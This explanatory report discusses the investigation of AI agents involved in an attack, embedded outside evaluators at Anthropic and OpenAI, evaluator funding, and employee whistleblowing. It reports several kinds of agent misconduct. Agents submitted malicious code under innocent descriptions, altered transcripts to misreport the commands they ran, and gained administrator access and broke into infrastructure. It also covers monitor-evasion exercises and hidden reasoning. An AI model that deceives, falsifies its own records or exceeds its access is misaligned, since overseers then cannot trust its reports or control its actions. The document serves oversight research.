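In late July OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour in the attack. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, after their draft reports raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. The extra visits helped them correct a mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had thought a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

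OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person would need more than 30 working years to read them all. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole AAL-1 audit would cost.

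The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third did not make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in the time. Greenblatt, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

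Another problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. A reader from a different developer would have been safer, at least for checking the most important findings.

Mother Jones fairly calls this "not exactly a complete study", and METR lists the weaknesses itself. But the investigators could not have covered so much material in the time without AI help. To check completeness, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If all 100 messages in such a sample trace back, an investigator can be 95% confident that the dataset covers at least 97% of the relevant messages (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). However, many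 transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had edited or deleted messages, but agents had gained administrator access to the relevant system before OpenAI copied the messages out. An append-only log with outside witnesses could have shown whether agents had changed any messages.

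The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and a later break-in to its infrastructure by agents. Within those limits, the investigators established a good deal about what the agents did and why. They did not assess whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments, which would have required records of how OpenAI approved the tests, what its monitors reported and how its staff responded.

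## Access, independence and publication rights of outside reviewers

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked within limits they had agreed with OpenAI. Every outside reviewer of an AI company works under terms that determine what she may see, whom she may question, what she may publish and who pays her. These terms also affect how much readers can learn from her report. Suppose ten companies each commission a review, four of the reviewers find serious problems, and three of those four companies block the report. The public will see seven reports, six of them favourable, and will think the industry has far fewer serious problems than it does, even if every word in the seven reports is true.

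### Earlier reviews

METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about its safety claims. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR writes that it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

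METR saw signs that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. A later model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test could never settle whether it had, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

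Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case at more length. A model may do its worst damage while only staff are using it, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a final checkpoint, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

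METR had more freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and publicly assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. So an outsider could publish an unfavourable verdict on an AI company before anyone had promised employee-like access. But METR was mainly judging Anthropic's own document, using evidence the company had chosen.

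### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works temporarily inside a company, with access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in such evaluators, as the first step of his plan to slow AI development. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

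These phrases left a lot open. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which spells out what a credible arrangement would need:

1. The evaluators are independent. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or gives them other significant business, their pay doesn't depend on what they find, and they have full editorial control.
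2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where their conclusions differ from each other's and from its own.
3. The evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
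4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off the evaluators' funding.
5. The evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders. They can also talk to relevant staff candidly and one on one.

Some signatories came from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which all later worked with the companies, so they were stating the terms they wanted for their own organisations. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had less to gain.

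Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

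Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only redactions of confidential information, not the right to approve the full text of reports. The accusation comes from unnamed people, and the companies have a stake in the matter, but the terms that emerged fit the companies' replies fairly well.

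### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough.

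Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the text, so readers would know that something relevant was missing.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's.

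SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. One of the main thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns these weapons, yet the outside expert reviewing them still needs permission to speak. Anthropic gives newcomers fewer rights until they have shown that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after this review. A trial period is reasonable, as long as nobody assumes that every evaluator at Anthropic has as much freedom as METR.

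Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that regulators don't need the bank's consent to send examiners, whereas METR came at Anthropic's invitation.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks, unlike AI companies, get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, because reviewers who get access to everything an employee can read then have to read it all. Krell sells security services and had no inside knowledge of METR's work, but the Hugging Face investigation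 supports his argument, since its three investigators had far more material than they could read.

METR's six reviewers also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it will make comparing companies harder for METR, and such comparisons were a large part of the value of its four-company report in May.

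### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the four organisations will get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Their first assessments concern the alignment of models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. The published terms for Apollo and Transluce are detailed enough to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

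| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
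| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Redactions of confidential information; limits on what staff say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. According to thezvi, METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study the inner workings of models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. This work may well make the models safer, but it sounds more like technical help than a check on the company.

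Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal written statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

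In the invented example, an engineer mentions that the developer's model became much faster in mid-March. Under Apollo's terms, the reviewer couldn't publish that remark. She could still report the compression if the server logs showed a second hash, but if the developer had deleted the logs, she could report it only if the developer signed a statement against itself. Such a rule is reasonable, since employees make mistakes and a signed statement, unlike a recollection, makes the company accountable if it is false. But interviews are most valuable where no record exists, for example when a manager has told a tester to skip a test, and in those cases the rule gives the company the most control.

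Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its own terms on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms give it access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because the invented developer's promise covers only what staff do with a model inside the company. A reviewer with Transluce's terms could discover the 4,000 sessions on an untested version and be unable to tell the public about them until the developer released the model. The restriction matters at OpenAI too, because the main participant in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model.

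Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to at least the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. It can request more access during its work, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo, or ask for redactions, merely because the material is unfavourable. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. Damaging internal documents are nearly always confidential too, so OpenAI could give a permitted reason for withholding almost any of them. Redaction categories agreed in advance, as at Anthropic, should be easier to enforce than a rule about motives, because the two sides can argue about whether a passage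 fits a category without guessing why the company wants to remove it.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access is very narrow and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx compared the assessors' position to that of an "employee" who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

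OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and that there is a process for having OpenAI confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing the ones that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

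The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord, which asks for outside assessment of a company's safeguards. thezvi notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He considers the four organisations good choices and is glad the work is happening, but worries that OpenAI is walking back the pledge.

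OpenAI's point about standards is only partly fair. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and METR had already used AEF-1, the Forum's standard for such work, for its May report. Anthropic had shown in October that a company could give outsiders much broader access. But OpenAI called this a first phase, and Transluce says the two have agreed that they intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. The terms of that second round will be much better evidence than those of the first of whether OpenAI means to keep its promise.

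### What the reviewers have published so far

METR has published the most. On 20 October it released a review of how Anthropic's August Risk Report deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, and on 5 November a review of the report's section on automated research. On 22 October it published the results of an exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring of its own agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. The exercise took place before OpenAI's November agreements, so a company doesn't need a formal embedding programme to let outsiders do useful work on its systems.

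METR's November assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research has had the greatest effect. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a weak survey and for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, METR could use internal data and interviews with staff. NPR reports that METR found AI was significantly speeding up model development at Anthropic, and that the assessment led to calls for new regulation and to concern in the field about how close the top companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own. Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met five days after METR reviewed the automated-research section, though it may have decided this independently.

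The assessment is also the first hard test of Anthropic's terms. METR published conclusions that caused alarm about the company, which Anthropic's lack of a veto was meant to allow, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind them. The arrangement therefore protects METR's right to state its conclusions much better than it protects readers' ability to verify them. Readers who don't already trust METR gain less from the assessment than METR's level of access would suggest.

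OpenAI's assessors have had less time. Transluce was due to start in early December 2026, so its six-week assessment will run into January. Apollo gave no start date for its four-month assessment. It plans to publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

### Comparison with the proposed conditions

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the Forum's condition on access. The main shortfall is that it excludes the models' architecture, while the Forum allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. OpenAI's arrangements are much further from meeting the condition, because the evaluators can't freely choose whom they talk to or which models they examine.

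OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators. It signed four organisations at once, and two of them, METR and Apollo, will study overlapping questions about whether models misbehave in training, so readers may be able to compare their answers. But all four work on alignment and safeguards, whereas Anthropic has also brought in a specialist in biological weapons. The Forum asks for several evaluators covering a range of risks, and neither company yet has such a group with full publication rights.

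Transluce can communicate directly with the Safety and Security Committee, which fits well with what the Forum wants for reviewers' contact with the board. If OpenAI redacts an important finding, the committee will still see it.

Protection against retaliation is harder to assess, because the easiest way for a company to retaliate is not to invite the evaluator back, which requires no lawsuit or explanation. In one encouraging case, METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. But this is a single case, and Anthropic has a strong interest in being seen to tolerate criticism.

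Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot follows that design closely, because OpenAI agreed to have four such claims assessed. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted less, agreeing to scoped access, which it called an ambitious first step.

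With a narrow scope, a team of six can probably say something definite about four claims in four months, whereas a team with access to everything could spend that time working out what to read. But a narrow scope also makes the developer's influence over it very important, since the worst problem may lie in a model or period that nobody agreed to examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least find out how narrow the scope was.

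The least developed part of both arrangements is what the companies must do in response to findings. The announced terms cover what the evaluators may see and publish, but they don't oblige either company to stop a training run or delay a release because of what an evaluator finds. For now, the findings influence the companies mainly through publicity and the boards that receive them.

### Who pays, and who chooses

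Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, is a well-known warning about paid reviewers. According to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Money can also influence reviewers who aren't corrupt. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which finds that such incentives systematically bias findings towards what management wants to hear.

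METR mostly avoids this problem. It takes no money from AI companies and is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. It accepts free access to models, however, and OpenAI provided the computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace.

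Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work, and each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criterion and also seems to conflict with the Forum's rule against other significant business between a company and its evaluator. Anthropic says a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

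At OpenAI, the doubts about independence concern Goodfire. According to a report by The Information, cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing that much money to stay separate could count in Goodfire's favour, but a firm that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

A reviewer can also depend on a company without being paid by it. METR needs access to frontier models for most of its work, and only a few companies can provide it. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, a type of business that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose, and it offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If Apollo hopes to sell to AI developers, it has a commercial reason to avoid offending them. Its conflict-of-interest rules bar any employee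 with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, but they can't deal with an interest the whole firm shares.

The companies also choose their evaluators, and OpenAI reviews the individual Transluce staff who will be embedded. Transluce writes that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could use it to reject the candidates most critical of it. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because rejected candidates may never learn why.

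David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Clubic reports METR's answer that it receives no funding from the large AI companies. That doesn't fully address his point, because people who share a worldview may go easy on each other or share an exaggerated idea of the danger. The Forum's demand for several evaluators with differing viewpoints addresses this concern better than any rule about money.

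The field is probably still too small for that. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and studied models at Google and Meta for its May report. Apollo is assessing OpenAI's models after several joint research projects with the company. People with the right skills have often worked at an AI company and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell. They may also hope to work at one later, much as some regulators go on to work in the industries they oversaw. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are normally waits before someone moves between an evaluator and an AI company. Longer waits would reduce the conflict but also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

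Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for up to ten. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies must in the United Kingdom. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

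The fund would remove the direct commercial tie that corrupted Andersen's work, which makes it a clear improvement on a company hiring its own reviewer. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, to provide the first money and convene the founding members, so the companies could influence who runs the fund. Rotation would also be difficult with so few qualified organisations. An assessor paid by the fund would still have to negotiate with the company for the right to enter it, read its messages and publish what she finds, unless the companies accepted common terms when they joined the fund or a law imposed them.

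## Proving compliance to employees

Employees can use a company's unreleased models and talk to the people who test them without negotiating for access, so the company can show employees records that it would never publish. But most employees can't tell whether the company kept a given promise, because AI companies restrict sensitive information to the teams that need it.

At the invented developer, the engineers who compressed the tested checkpoint on 10 March knew that the weights had changed but had never seen the safety officer's sign-off. The officer knew which checkpoint the testers had used but not that anyone had compressed it, so neither had reason to think that the developer had broken its promise. If they could have read each other's records, either could have noticed the mismatch that afternoon, weeks before the reviewer arrived.

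### Employees as witnesses

Employees often know about a problem before any outsider does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter's source is The New York Times, so this account is second-hand. If it is accurate, a reviewer who had interviewed those two employees in the spring could have learned of the weakness before the agents exploited it. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered their earlier questions in August.

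Employees also act on what they learn. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly days after METR reported on the attack, and his warning about the technology led lawmakers to get involved. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for slower development. AI companies compete hard for these employees, so evidence that persuades or alarms them matters to management.

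Employees' confidence that the company keeps its commitments is weaker evidence for outsiders. Many employees own shares in the company, and most chose to work there because they think well of it. An employee who says the company broke a promise usually has much more to lose than one who says the promise was kept, so outsiders should give the complaint more weight.

### What a company can show its staff

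Read access to sign-offs and exceptions is probably the most useful thing to give employees. Suppose that 20 engineers at the invented developer load models onto servers, and each has a 10% chance of comparing the model's hash with the one on the sign-off. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 88% (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). In practice each may assume that somebody else has checked, so the servers should compare the hashes automatically and alert the engineers when they differ. Exceptions need to be read by people, because if the developer has exempted a session as a test, the person who ran it may know that it was ordinary work.

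A company can also notify all staff before it changes its safety framework and whenever it misses a deadline. The notice of a change should show the old wording beside the new and leave staff time to object. The notice of a missed deadline should come automatically from a calendar, because the team that missed the deadline has little reason to announce it.

Named sign-offs show who was responsible for a decision. If they also record dissent, a tester who objected can check that the record states her objection accurately, which no outside reviewer could do without asking her. Naming dissenters may expose them to pressure, so the company could show their names to the board and only their arguments to everyone else.

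After an outside review, the company could give staff a less redacted version of the report than the public gets. Some employees will already know the redacted information, and staff are well placed to notice mistakes, such as METR's early misreading of an agent's name at OpenAI.

Anonymous surveys can reach people who would never write to a compliance office. But a survey of a team of six isn't really anonymous, and staff may suspect that the company can trace their answers. A method called randomised response protects them better. Suppose an outside firm asks 400 employees of an AI developer whether they know of a broken safety commitment. Each tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" regardless on heads, and answers honestly on tails. If nobody knew of a breach, about 200 would say yes. If 220 say yes, then about 20 of the roughly 200 who answered honestly said yes, so the best estimate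 is that 10% of staff know of a breach.

No single "yes" incriminates anybody, but the result is noisy, since chance alone would produce 220 or more "yes" answers about 3% of the time. The survey also doesn't show what the breach was, or whether 40 people know of one breach or several. It can only give a reviewer a reason to investigate further.

### Copies of the log in employees' hands

Employees can help protect the records as well as read them. If a company keeps an append-only log, it can send every employee a daily copy of the log's root, the signed hash that summarises all its entries.

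Suppose that in June the invented developer replaces the sign-off of 3 March with one that leaves out the tester's objection. If an employee who kept the root from March asks for proof that the current log extends the old one, the developer won't be able to give it. The root is short enough to fit on a slip of paper. If the developer has 1,000 employees and each has only a 1% chance of keeping a particular day's root, the chance that nobody keeps it is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1000), again assuming that they act independently.

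Employees have to keep their copies of the roots somewhere the company can't reach, which rules out its email and laptops. But OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists taking company documents outside its IT system as a form of theft, unless the law protects it. Taking a root home might break a rule like that, so the company would have to permit it in writing. It should also let people keep their copies after they leave, because former employees are harder to pressure. Staff need to compare their roots with one another's and with at least one outsider's, in case the company sends different versions to different people.

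No AI company is publicly known to give its employees such copies. Doing so would cost a company that already has a log almost nothing.

### The channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

An employee who finds a discrepancy needs a way to report it. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents where someone may be using its services to cause harm, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

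AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analysed the policy behind the anonymous channel when Anthropic first published it. The channel runs on software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, and outside research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it too. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published at the time. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy and so has a stake in whether a breach is found. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic therefore called for a separate route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. Under the current version, the board also gets quarterly updates on staff reports.

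OpenAI's policy, dated 12 January 2026, is broader. It applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and covers both misconduct and concerns about AI safety. Staff can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line" run by the Compliance team. The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone.

The next steps depend on how OpenAI classifies the report. For misconduct, the company assigns an investigator, aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

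The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts only intentional violations of safety policies as misconduct. So if an employee discovers that a team accidentally skipped a required test, there may be no formal investigation, and the board will hear of it only if someone decides to escalate it. That process suits a debate about whether a model is too dangerous to release much better than it suits a broken promise like this one, because an investigator could establish whether the team ran the test.

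Other companies have disclosed less. In answers published as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI had a public policy, xAI and Anthropic had private policies at the time, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Even a public policy doesn't show whether the reporting channel works. AIWI separates openness about the policy from openness about its results, such as whether people who reported were satisfied and whether they suffered retaliation. Employees deciding whether to use a channel would learn more from those results than from the policy itself. If a channel has received no reports, the company may have had no breaches, or its staff may not trust the channel.

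An employee may also be unable to enforce the promises. AIWI explains that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless they say so, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will. It also cites research in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that using the approved channel doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation, though it doesn't establish that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because most people report internally first.

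### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees rights that a company can't withdraw. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would add federal rights.

| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, current or former |
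| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
| Whom they may tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior at the company |
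| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework can be protected even if the danger is small. This makes the law much more useful for proving compliance than if it protected only warnings about catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned in the spring that OpenAI's test monitoring was weak might have struggled to show a danger on that scale.

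At the hypothetical developer, SB 53 would cover the safety officer and the testers but probably not the engineers who compressed the model. The engineers would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell the government or a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It would not help them if the danger involved no violation of law.

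SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. If a covered employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A dated copy of her report would greatly help her case.

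Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who speaks to a journalist or an outside evaluator. OpenAI's policy similarly lets staff go to any government agency or to Congress without telling the company, but treats unauthorised disclosure to other third parties as misconduct. The policy's appendix for the European Union notes that the law there can protect public disclosure in limited cases, for example when the company and the authorities have failed to act on a report.

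In 2024, employees asked for more than this in an open letter known as "A Right to Warn", whose signatories included former OpenAI staff. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports that they wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. Two years later, the most public dispute yet between an AI company and its safety staff centred on contact with an independent organisation.

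### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response to the attack.

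The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the case to a disagreement about how future models should reason. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning. In the summer of 2026 they worried about new designs that would let models do more of their reasoning out of sight. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni helped write a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he was authorised to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

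On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired all three a week later. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking confidential information to The Information.

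OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside group. It denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but doesn't describe it. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

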